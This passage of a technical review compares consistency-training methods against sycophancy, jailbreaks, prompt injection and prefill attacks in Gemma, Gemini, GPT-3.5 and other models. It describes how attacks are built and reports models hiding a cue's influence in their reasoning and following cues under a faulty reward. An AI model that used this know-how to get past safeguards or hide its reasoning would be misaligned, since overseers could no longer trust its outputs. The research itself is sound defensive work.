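Besides the user's opinion, the two prompts in the date example differ in their instruction on how to respond. The clean prompt has the instruction to verbalise thinking and go step by step, while the wrapped prompt has "Consider all different aspects, then respond". Chua and colleagues varied this instruction so that the model would not come to depend on one fixed phrase. In the pairs whose target was a bare answer, the instruction was something like "Provide the solution right off the bat".

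These lines are effort instructions, and the targets comply with them. To reduce its loss, GPT-3.5 had to disregard the user's opinion while still using the wrapped prompt's wording to decide whether to reason or answer at once. Chua and colleagues did not intend this as a test of selectivity and did not report response lengths. Training pairs for emphasis might similarly keep a model responsive to real instructions if the wrapped prompts included such instructions and the targets followed them.

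The clean prompt in the example also says that it is "very important" to keep to the answer format, while the wrapped prompt does not. If that phrase had made GPT-3.5 work harder, training would have taught it to work harder even without the phrase. Training a model to ignore emphasis would require putting the emphatic wording only in the wrapped prompt.

### Why some suggestions are correct

The training cue was a statement that the user thinks a particular option is right. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of it, and Chua and colleagues varied where it appeared in the prompt. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was correct about a quarter of the time on questions with four options.

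If the suggested option had always been wrong, the model could have lowered its loss by treating the user's opinion as evidence against that option. Suppose the clean response is right 78% of the time, roughly GPT-3.5's average on the training questions, and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A suggestion that is always wrong would then match the target only about 7% of the time. A random suggestion matches it 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so the user's opinion gives no evidence for or against an option.

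A model that had learned to avoid suggestions would do very well on a test in which every suggestion is wrong, but it would give wrong answers to users who are right. Random suggestions prevent this failure. They don't make the model use a correct suggestion, and later experiments examined that separately.

Some training cues were negative, meaning the user said that an option was not the answer. The appendix says the user rejects the correct option in these cues, but in its example the user rejects a wrong one, so the negative cues were apparently sometimes accurate too.

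Training on emphasis would need similar care. If every emphatic training prompt contained an easy question, the targets would all be short, and the model might learn to give short answers when a prompt contains capitals. To prevent this, easy and hard questions would have to appear in the same proportions with and without emphasis.

### Measuring biased reasoning

Chua and colleagues trained on 10,000 BCT examples, half with a chain of thought and half with a direct answer. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the model's general behaviour. The BCT questions came from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard, while most of the testing used HellaSwag, LogiQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The suggested answer was the only cue used in training, so the other eight kinds of cue were held out. Most cues had 600 test questions. Results for trained models are averages over eight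 fine-tuning runs.

Fine-tuning a model on its own output could change its behaviour even without cues in the prompts. Chua and colleagues therefore trained a *self-training control* on the model's own responses to clean prompts. A reduction in bias that also appears in the control cannot be attributed to pairing clean prompts with wrapped ones.

Their measure is the *biased reasoning rate*:

$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{answer matches the cue} \mid x') - P(\text{answer matches the cue} \mid x).$$

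The subtraction is needed because GPT-3.5 chose the same wrong option 12.5% of the time even when it wasn't suggested. That is about the rate expected from a model that gets 62% of the questions right and spreads its errors evenly over three options. With the suggestion, it chose the option 35.5% of the time, so its biased reasoning rate was 23.0%. Chua and colleagues subtracted the original model's baseline from the trained models' rates too.

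For the two cues that favour no particular option, the measure is how often the model changes its answer, with an assumed baseline of zero.

Imran and colleagues count switches on individual questions because comparing averages can hide changes that cancel out. In their example, a model switches towards the cue on half of its questions and away from it on the other half, so its average rate stays the same even though the cue changed every answer. Average token counts would have the same problem if emphasis lengthened some responses and shortened others.

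### Effects on the trained cue and eight others

The table gives biased reasoning rates in percent. An average for the held-out cues is in the last row.

| Cue | What the model sees | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user's opinion that an option is right | 23.0 | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user's doubt after a correct answer | 49.5 | 38.6 | 17.0 |
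| Post hoc | A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33.2 | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| Wrong label | The same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | 35.5 | 27.5 | 10.3 |
| Wrong argument | Someone else's reasoning for a wrong option | 66.8 | 72.0 | 59.2 |
| Black squares | A mark beside the right option in earlier examples, now beside a wrong one | 51.7 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then a good bet that lost or a bad one that won | 34.4 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
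| Distractor fact | Trivia about the letters in one option | 13.5 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Answer order | Two responses to compare, then the same two in reverse order | 51.2 | 48.2 | 48.6 |
| Held-out average | | 42.5 | 37.4 | 26.6 |

(The paper's appendix appears to have swapped the labels on the wrong-argument and distractor-fact rows. As printed, the share of answers that matched the distractor fact and the share that were correct would add up to more than 100%. The rows here follow the corrected order, which also agrees with the figures in the paper's discussion.)

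The rate fell from 23% to 3% on the trained cue and from 43% to 27% on the held-out cues, which Chua and colleagues report as a 37% reduction for the held-out cues. The control showed about a third of each improvement. Compared with the control instead of the original model, the reduction on held-out cues is about 29%, which is still substantial for training on a single kind of cue.

The benefit varied a lot between cues. It was large for the user's doubt, the wrong label and the black squares. The squares are a formatting pattern that expresses no opinion, so the model must have learned something broader than ignoring what the user believes. With the wrong argument, the rate only dropped from 67% to 59%, though it rose to 72% in the control. For answer order, BCT did no better than the control.

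The result on arguments may be weak because the training cues contained almost no reasoning. The user stated an opinion, sometimes claiming to have done some research, and the model could learn to ignore it. A wrong argument contains a chain of steps that the model can copy, and the paper notes that GPT-3.5 tended to do so.

Several of the test prompts include a warning that the cue may be unreliable. The wrong-argument prompt contains a request not to be biased by the argument, yet the original GPT-3.5 still gave the argued-for answer 79% of the time. The wrong-label prompt contains a request to ignore any incorrect labels. A lower biased reasoning rate on these prompts could partly reflect the model following such requests better. An emphasis cue would normally come without such a warning.

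Reducing the cues' influence also made the model more accurate. When the user suggested a wrong option, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.0%, close to the original model's 61.7% with no suggestion. After the user expressed doubt, the model kept or recovered the correct answer in 83.0% of cases, up from 50.5%. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed, at 62.9% for the original model, 61.1% for the control and 61.5% after BCT.

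Chua and colleagues also read 971 chains of thought on MMLU questions, without knowing which model wrote each one, and rated how convincing the reasoning was when the answer matched the cue. Convincing arguments for the cued answer made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, 21.9% of the control model's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. Such responses are the hardest to catch by checking the reasoning, and BCT reduced them without using labels for good and bad reasoning steps.

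One variant trained the model on cues only in direct-answer examples and then tested it with chains of thought. This lowered the held-out average to 29.9%, compared with 26.6% for the main version, so most of the effect carried over from short answers to written reasoning. Another variant trained on 2,000 BCT examples and 98,000 ordinary instruction examples, and lowered the average to 28.1%. Increasing the share of BCT data did not always help, perhaps because the model overfitted to the single cue.

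### No improvement across paraphrases

If BCT had taught GPT-3.5 to attend only to the substance of a question, the model should also have become steadier when the wording changed. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and checked that the right answer stayed the same. They then computed the entropy of the model's ten answers to each question,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

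where *p_k* is the share of paraphrases that led to option *k*. Ten identical answers give 0 bits. Seven answers of A, two of B and one of C give 1.16.

GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training. After BCT it averaged 1.10, as did the control. GPT-4 averaged 0.76, so GPT-3.5 had room to improve.

This is also the closest the paper comes to testing emphasis. The instructions to GPT-4 listed all capitals as a possible change of style and exaggeration as a possible label, so some of the paraphrases probably looked like emphatic prompts. Chua and colleagues did not break the results down by style, and they measured which answer the model chose, not how long it worked. But training on suggested answers did not reduce the model's sensitivity to the wider set of changes in wording, so removing a response to emphasis would probably require training on emphatic prompts directly.

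### Did the model stop following instructions?

A user's opinion and a user's instruction can look alike, since both appear next to a question and favour some responses over others. Chua and colleagues worried that a model trained to ignore opinions might begin to ignore instructions, and they tested this in two ways.

The broader test was MT-Bench, which *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced. It has 80 conversations in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and a language model grades the responses. GPT-3.5 scored 8.35 out of 10 before training and 8.41 after BCT. It scored 8.25 after BCT without the ordinary instruction-following examples, although a table in the appendix gives 8.31.

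These scores rule out a general collapse in obedience, but a narrow loss could easily have gone unnoticed. If the trained model ignored an instruction in 4 of the 80 conversations and lost two points in each, its average would drop by 0.1, the same as the gap between 8.35 and 8.25. The average covers writing, coding and general knowledge, so it probably wouldn't change much if the model became less responsive to "check every step".

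The score does not measure effort either. A model that stopped making requested checks would score the same on questions where its first attempt was right. Longer responses may also score higher or lower, depending on the grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several model graders on answers padded with extra text. Three, including a Llama model, favoured the padded version, Claude favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The score could therefore stay the same even if response length changed.

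For a more targeted test, Chua and colleagues chose tasks that a model trained to ignore misleading text might fail. The tasks come from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, even when it contains something odd that the model would normally fix. In Memo Trap, the model must end a well-known phrase differently from usual. In Redefine, a familiar symbol or word is given a new meaning. Chua and colleagues say these tasks generally require the model to repeat a user's mistake.

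| Task | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT, 2% of the data | BCT, main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 71.3% | 63.9% | 60.1% | 56.8% |
| Redefine | 54.4% | 55.3% | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Resisting Correction | 31.4% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 28.4% |
| All three | 52.4% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 45.0% |

Overall accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model overgeneralised and began ignoring instructions that only seemed misleading. The control model, which was trained without any cues, also lost 2.9 points, so overgeneralisation can explain at most 4.5 points of the 7.4-point drop.

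Most of the damage was on Memo Trap, where the user asks for something unusual and the model fails by giving the usual thing instead. "Repeating a mistake" is a loose description of that task, since the user has not made an error. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes all three tasks as tests of whether a model follows instructions over its prior expectations. On that description, the result is a more serious warning for selectivity, because BCT made the model somewhat less likely to follow legitimate but unexpected requests, a category that also includes "check every step" on an easy sum.

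The version with 2% BCT data did much better. Its overall accuracy was 49.9%, about the same as the control's, and it kept nearly all of the benefit on held-out cues. It trained on five times as many examples, most of them ordinary instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller share of BCT data. Even so, mixing a little cue training into a lot of ordinary training looks like the safer starting point for work on emphasis.

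Accuracy on these tasks also doesn't measure how much a model reasons. A model could copy a sentence correctly using few tokens, or reason at length and still "correct" it. Accuracy and the amount of reasoning can be related, however. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* found that all the models it tested did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning. A lower score after BCT could therefore come from less reasoning, less obedience or both. Chua and colleagues did not report token counts, which might help distinguish these explanations.

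### When there is no clean prompt

BCT needs a version of the prompt without the cue. This is easy to make when the cue is a suggested answer, because the trainer starts with a plain question and adds the suggestion. But no such version exists when the cue is answer order, since two responses have to appear in some order. Chua and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They could use answer order only as a held-out test, where BCT had no more effect than the control.

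Imran and colleagues describe a related difficulty with cues spread through a text. A model can infer a user's views from many small details, so deleting any single phrase would not remove the cues.

Most emphasis cues easily avoid this limit, because a trainer can add capitals or a claim of importance to a plain question. Urgency that runs through a long email is harder to handle, because rewriting the email in a calm tone might also remove a deadline or a reason for care. Starting with a calm email and adding the urgency would be safer.

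## Matching internal activations in Gemma and Gemini

BCT trains a model on the text it writes. Irpan and colleagues asked whether training could instead act on the model's internal state while it processes the prompt. Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), moves the residual-stream activations on the wrapped prompt towards those on the clean prompt. They expected ACT either to be too difficult to train or to clearly beat BCT, but report that neither happened.

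### Copying activations between runs

They first tried *activation patching*, which records activations in one run of a model and writes them over the activations in another. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on clean multiple-choice questions and saved the activations. Then they ran it on the same questions with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and replaced the activations at every layer and prompt token with the saved ones. They padded the start of the shorter prompt so that both prompts were the same length. The model then wrote its answer without any more activations being replaced.

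Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without patching and 86% of the time with it. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. (The paper's main text describes patching all prompt tokens, while its diagram and the post by Irpan and colleagues describe patching only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.)

A rate of 86% is probably close to the maximum. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of unmodified MMLU questions right. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick any given wrong option 13% of the time without a suggestion, so the maximum is about 87%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to ordinary factual errors, or to the model attending to the suggestion after patching stops.

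Patching requires a clean version of every prompt a user sends, so it is impractical as a defence. ACT is meant to train the same effect into the model's weights.

### The ACT loss

Write *h* for the residual-stream vector at token *t* after layer ℓ. In the notation of the BCT loss, the ACT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|\,h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x') - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

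The expectation is a plain average over all layers and all matching tokens. The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which treats the clean activations as constants.

Suppose the vector had only two numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. If it is (3, −1) on the clean prompt and (2, 1) on the wrapped one, the squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5, and training moves the second vector towards the first. If both could move, the model could lower the loss by moving both to (2.5, 0), or by producing the same activations for every prompt. Keeping the target fixed removes the incentive to do either. But the loss doesn't include the new model's activations on the clean prompt, so these can still drift as a side effect.

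Irpan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 10⁻⁴ because even small gradients from activations can change behaviour a lot. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses the same factor but justifies it by the risk of numerical overflow when squaring activations, which can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more.

ACT uses only prompts, so it doesn't require sampling responses. Its loss therefore has no target for response length, unlike BCT's. ACT could change how much work a model does only by changing the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

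### Which tokens the loss covers

When Irpan and colleagues trained on every token position, the model's behaviour diverged. They therefore restricted the loss to the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. Take "What is 2+2?" as the clean prompt and "A maths expert usually answers 5." as the cue. With a simplified division into tokens, the rule works like this:

| Position of the cue | Tokens outside the loss | Tokens in the loss |
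|---|---|---|
| Before the question | A · maths · expert · usually · answers · 5 · . | What · is · 2 · + · 2 · ? · end marker |
| After the question | What · is · 2 · + · 2 · ? · A · maths · expert · usually · answers · 5 · . | end marker |

These models process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. When the cue comes first, it can alter the activations on every token of the question, and ACT trains the model to undo this. When the cue comes last, it can't affect the question's activations, and the end marker is the only text after the cue that has a counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although ACT still reduced their success.

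This matters for emphasis, which people often add at the end of a prompt. Adding "THIS IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!" after a question would leave only the closing tokens to train on. Typing the question in capitals would change most of its tokens, so those would drop out of the match too. Wherever the cue appears, the model can still attend to it while writing the response, and ACT applies no penalty during the response.

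### A tie on suggested answers

The main comparison used four Gemma models and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini ran with thinking turned off, so the results provide no evidence about chain-of-thought length. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that best balanced safety and helpfulness on validation data.

They compared ACT and BCT with two other methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred response came from the clean prompt and the rejected one from the wrapped prompt. The other method was supervised fine-tuning on *stale data*, meaning responses from an older model. These responses can be worse than what the current model would write and can follow guidelines the developer has since changed.

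For sycophancy, the stale responses were those of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the original BCT experiments. In the table, the first number is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided a suggested wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Untrained | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
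| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Averaged over the five models, ACT and BCT each raised avoidance by about 10 points, but the tie comes from the Gemma models. On Gemini, ACT raised avoidance by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT raised avoidance by 3.2 points, a small but clear improvement. The untrained Gemini model already resisted most suggestions, so neither method had much room to improve it.

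On Gemma 2 2B, ACT reached 64%, compared with 86% from patching, so training produced only about two-fifths of the improvement that patching did. The suffix rule may explain some of the gap, if the patching test covered every token.

Training on stale data cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. This is an extreme case, because the data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than Gemini. DPO was the most effective method on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

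All of the suggestions in the test were wrong, so avoidance scores cannot show whether a model ignores suggestions or has learned to reject them. Irpan and colleagues also describe the training suggestions as wrong, although they say they used the dataset from the original BCT experiments, where the suggested option was random. Gupta and colleagues later tested the methods on correct suggestions.

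### Jailbreaks and refusals on Gemini

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt was a plainly harmful request and the wrapped prompt hid the same request in role-play, added text or a long list of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean version and complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

They tested the trained models on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

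| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Stale data | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, up from 6%. Much of this increase is probably due to the training data, in which every target was a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the pairs well. Irpan and colleagues left out the usual examples of harmless requests to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce the problem. Some BCT runs with other settings were somewhat less safe but refused fewer harmless requests.

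ACT was weaker and more selective. On ClearHarm, one of the jailbreak sets, it reduced the attack success rate from 54.4% to 16.9% for one Gemma 2 model and from 71.3% to 13.5% for the other. The rate stayed above 55% for both Gemma 3 models. None of the four models became noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. The paper says ACT had "virtually no impact on benign refusals", which fits the Gemma results better than the Gemini ones. On Gemini, the share of harmless requests answered fell by 5.5 points, though this could be noise because the test had only 191 such requests.

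The stale responses, which came from the previous-generation Gemini 2.0 Flash, worked much better here than in the sycophancy test. The model trained on them answered more harmless requests than the BCT model and still stopped most jailbreaks. Its MMLU accuracy was 84.9%, against 85.4% for BCT, a difference too small to be reliable. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash was not outdated enough to do harm.

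So fresh data did not always produce a better model, but it has another advantage regardless of these scores. If a developer changes how the model should respond to ordinary requests, new BCT targets will reflect the change automatically. For example, a developer who shortened the model's default responses would not have to rewrite a dataset of targets.

### Two losses, two different changes

ACT and BCT appear to change the model's internals in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. The ACT loss, which measures the distance between activations on the clean and wrapped prompts, increased during BCT, while the BCT loss hardly changed during ACT. Both trained models resisted suggestions about equally well, so BCT must have produced similar answers without making the internal states more alike.

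Gemini refused jailbreaks after either kind of training, but after ACT it gave longer explanations and more often stayed in a role while withholding the harmful information. Irpan and colleagues think BCT may make responses less varied because it trains on specific tokens. This is their impression from reading transcripts, and they report no measurements of length, but it is consistent with ACT having no target responses.

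Using both losses at once gave nearly the same result as BCT alone. ACT works best with a very small weight, so the BCT gradient may have outweighed the ACT gradient. In another test on Gemma 2 2B, restricting ACT's updates to the second half of the layers reduced avoidance of suggested answers from 64.0% to 60.0%, which suggests that the earlier layers also contribute to sycophancy.

Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it fits into an ordinary fine-tuning pipeline and needs no access to activations. They also warn that either method could teach a model to ignore too much. They say that instruction-following suffered little, but the evidence they cite is the test on harmless requests, which recorded only whether the model refused, not whether it followed details such as a required format or a request to check its work. They acknowledge that the loss of attention to detail could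 be worse than their data suggest.

### Matching attention and MLP activations

The residual stream combines the outputs of many components, but consistency training can instead target one kind of component. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that do this. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how each token distributes its attention over earlier tokens. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches activations inside the *MLP*, the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens.

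In the models they used, the MLP multiplies its input *z* by two weight matrices and combines the results:

$$m = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,z) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,z,$$

where σ is a smooth nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. With *A* for the attention distribution of head *k*, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\ell}\,\cos\big(m_{t,\ell}(x'),\, m_{t,\ell}(x)\big),$$

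$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\ell,k}\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(A_{t,\ell,k}(x)\,\|\,A_{t,\ell,k}(x')\big).$$

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of two vectors, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine distance of zero even though their squared distance is 5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It stays finite even when one attention distribution assigns zero weight to a token that has positive weight in the other.

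As in ACT, the clean activations come from the original model and stay fixed. Gautam and colleagues trained small additions to the attention weights and left the MLP weights unchanged, so even MLPCT could change the MLP activations only by changing what attention passed on.

Five open-weight models were each trained on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. The table gives the biased reasoning rate on MMLU questions, in percent. A rate of zero means the suggestion has no effect on average.

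| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

All three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect, while BCT did very little. This contradicts the tie that Irpan and colleagues found using two of the same models. Tuning may explain the difference. Irpan and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for every method, whereas Gautam and colleagues report detailed sweeps only for their two new methods. BCT also failed to reduce jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B in Gautam and colleagues' tests, although Irpan and colleagues had used it to cut the success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. So the table is good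 evidence that internal matching can work, but it doesn't reliably show that internal matching beats a well-tuned BCT.

Training did not reduce every form of sycophancy to near zero. On a separate benchmark of political, philosophical and research opinions, where 50% agreement would mean no sycophancy, models agreed with the user about 90% of the time before training. They still averaged at least 80% after training with any of the internal methods.

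On jailbreaks, AttCT roughly halved the success rate on ClearHarm for both Gemma models. But it raised the rate from 6% to 27% on Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before training. MLPCT made little difference. (The paper contradicts itself on whether ACT was part of this test, so its ACT figures for jailbreaks are best disregarded.)

### Failures without a clean counterpart

Gautam and colleagues also applied the methods to other failures, including *prefill attacks*, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's response and the model continues from them. These words come after the prompt, so they cannot change any activation on it. The internal losses are therefore zero before training and provide no training signal. BCT compares outputs at the positions that the inserted words affect, and it reduced the extra compliance from these attacks to zero on both models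 tested.

When a user rejects every answer over 20 turns, Gemma 3 27B starts to write responses that a judge model rates as highly distressed. On general questions, 62.4% of its last-turn responses received this rating. BCT reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to between 84.8% and 89.6%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised it to 78.4%, so the internal losses may not have caused the whole increase. Gautam and colleagues argue that the clean prompt contains only the question, so most of the long conversation has no counterpart in it and the internal target barely specifies what the model should do.

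Emphasis falls somewhere between these cases. A single shouted sentence before a question suits internal matching because it can be removed. But the model's effort depends on choices made throughout the response, such as whether to check a step or call another tool. Gautam and colleagues recommend output-level training for behaviour that develops over a response, which would favour BCT or another method that trains on what the model writes.

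Their persona experiment also bears on selectivity, because two methods that removed the same unwanted response had quite different effects on prompts about harmless figures. A prompt containing many harmless biographical facts about a person can lead a model to answer as that person. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to ignore such facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 historical and fictional figures. BCT and MLPCT both stopped the model from adopting any of the identities. But with facts about harmless figures such as Einstein, MLPCT lowered a judge's score for the values in the responses from 90 to 60 out of 100, whereas BCT raised it to 100.

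### Transfer between failures

Gautam and colleagues examined whether training Gemma 3 27B against one failure would help with another. They used three trained models that they had selected for strong results.

BCT on jailbreak data reduced the model's biased reasoning on held-out sycophancy prompts to 42% of its original level. The same training barely changed the success rate of the jailbreaks themselves, which went from 49% to 51%. MLPCT on sycophancy data reduced the effect of prefill attacks from 52% to 34%, but it increased the frustration score from 4.50 to 5.91 on a scale of 0 to 10.

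The paper's main example of harmful transfer is BCT on frustration data. According to the main text, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87% because the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging. An appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*, which would be a large improvement, so the direction of the effect is unclear. These results show that a correction can spread beyond its training cue, but one model and a few comparisons are not enough to predict where it will spread.

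The evidence that the three internal methods, ACT, AttCT and MLPCT, resemble one another is better. Training with any one of them also lowered the losses of the other two. Gautam and colleagues computed the average change each method made to the activations of Gemma 3 4B. In a middle layer, the changes from the internal methods had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another, while the change from BCT was nearly unrelated to them. Copying a single layer's activation from the ACT-trained model into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had followed the wrong suggestion.

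The comparison with BCT is less informative because their BCT did not reduce the biased reasoning rate on Gemma 3 4B. The loss curves from Irpan and colleagues are better evidence of two distinct solutions, since both of their methods worked on that model.

### ACT before the reasoning starts

BCT takes more compute with reasoning models because each target may include thousands of tokens of reasoning, while ACT still needs only the prompt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested both methods on five reasoning models of roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

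Their jailbreaks rewrote the whole request, so the clean and wrapped prompts shared no wording at the end. They applied the loss to about six template tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reasoning. To limit side effects, they added a second loss on harmless prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}.$$

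The second term pairs each harmless prompt with itself, so the trained model has to keep the original model's activations on that prompt. This addresses the drift that the basic ACT loss does not prevent.

They also tested *prompt injection*, in which a document or other data given to the model contains an unwanted instruction. BCT sometimes did better against a fixed list of attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% of the attacks in one benchmark succeeded after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, and 57.4% of these adaptive attacks succeeded after BCT and 37.0% after ACT. ACT was the stronger defence against adaptive injections on four of the five models, though neither method worked well on Gemma 4 E4B. Against adaptive jailbreaks, ACT brought the success rate close to zero on three models. After jailbreak training, models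 trained with ACT scored a few points lower on MMLU than those trained with BCT.

Another test replaced the defended model's chain of thought with one from the undefended model that contained a decision to comply with a harmful request. Models trained with BCT often went on to comply, while those trained with ACT still refused. ACT seems to have set the refusal before the reasoning began, so changing the reasoning did not undo it.

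If the tokens just before the reasoning also influence how long a model thinks, ACT might make the model less likely to treat emphasis as a cue for effort, without training on any chains of thought. This is a conjecture, because Shah and colleagues studied refusal and injected instructions, not length. ACT could also interfere with legitimate control of reasoning effort. In Shah and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B example, the clean and wrapped prompts both contain the line "Reasoning: medium", and ACT matches activations that come after it. Training pairs for emphasis would need to cover several effort settings, with the same setting in both prompts of each pair, so that the model is not trained towards the activations of a single setting.

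## Training on the model's own samples

BCT and ACT both train a model to match a fixed record of what the original model did on the clean prompt. Imran and colleagues object that this record never includes the cue. A response to the clean prompt cannot discuss a cue, such as an opinion, that the prompt did not contain, so training on BCT targets also teaches the model not to mention the cue. This could lead to obfuscation, where the cue still influences the answer but the model no longer mentions it.

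An earlier experiment supports part of this objection. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of cue and tested it on five others. On the held-out cues, the share of answers that the cue influenced dropped from 10% to 2.5%. Among those influenced answers, the share whose reasoning admitted the influence dropped from 8% to 4%. Hidden influence is the product of the two parts:

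$$\text{hidden influence} = (1 - \text{share admitted}) \times \text{share influenced}.$$

It went from about 9% of all answers to about 2.5%. BCT therefore made hidden influence much rarer overall, although what remained was somewhat harder to spot. (The 4% also comes from a small number of influenced answers, so it is imprecise.)

Turpin and colleagues then reversed this benefit by using reinforcement learning with a faulty grader that rewarded the wrong answers the cues pointed to. All the models, including the one that had started with BCT, learned to follow the cues almost every time. The BCT model's reasoning acknowledged this in 1% of cases, compared with 11% for a model without BCT and 94% for one that had first been trained to acknowledge cues.

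### How rate matching works

Imran and colleagues designed rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) to change one chosen behaviour and leave the rest of the response alone. For each training question, the procedure is:

1. Sample *N* responses to the clean prompt and *N* to the wrapped prompt.
2. Use a classifier to give each response a value *T*, which is 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not. In the experiments, *T* is 1 when the final answer matches the cued option.
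3. Compute the share of responses with *T* = 1 on each prompt. Call this share *p_x* on the wrapped prompt and *p*_ref on the clean one.
4. Give each response to the wrapped prompt the reward

$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x).$$

Suppose the model picks the cued option in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. A response that picks the cued option earns a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response earns −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the cued answer less likely. If the rate with the cue dropped to 2%, below the 5% target, the signs would flip and picking the cued option would earn a small positive reward. So the model isn't rewarded for learning to reject whatever the user suggests.

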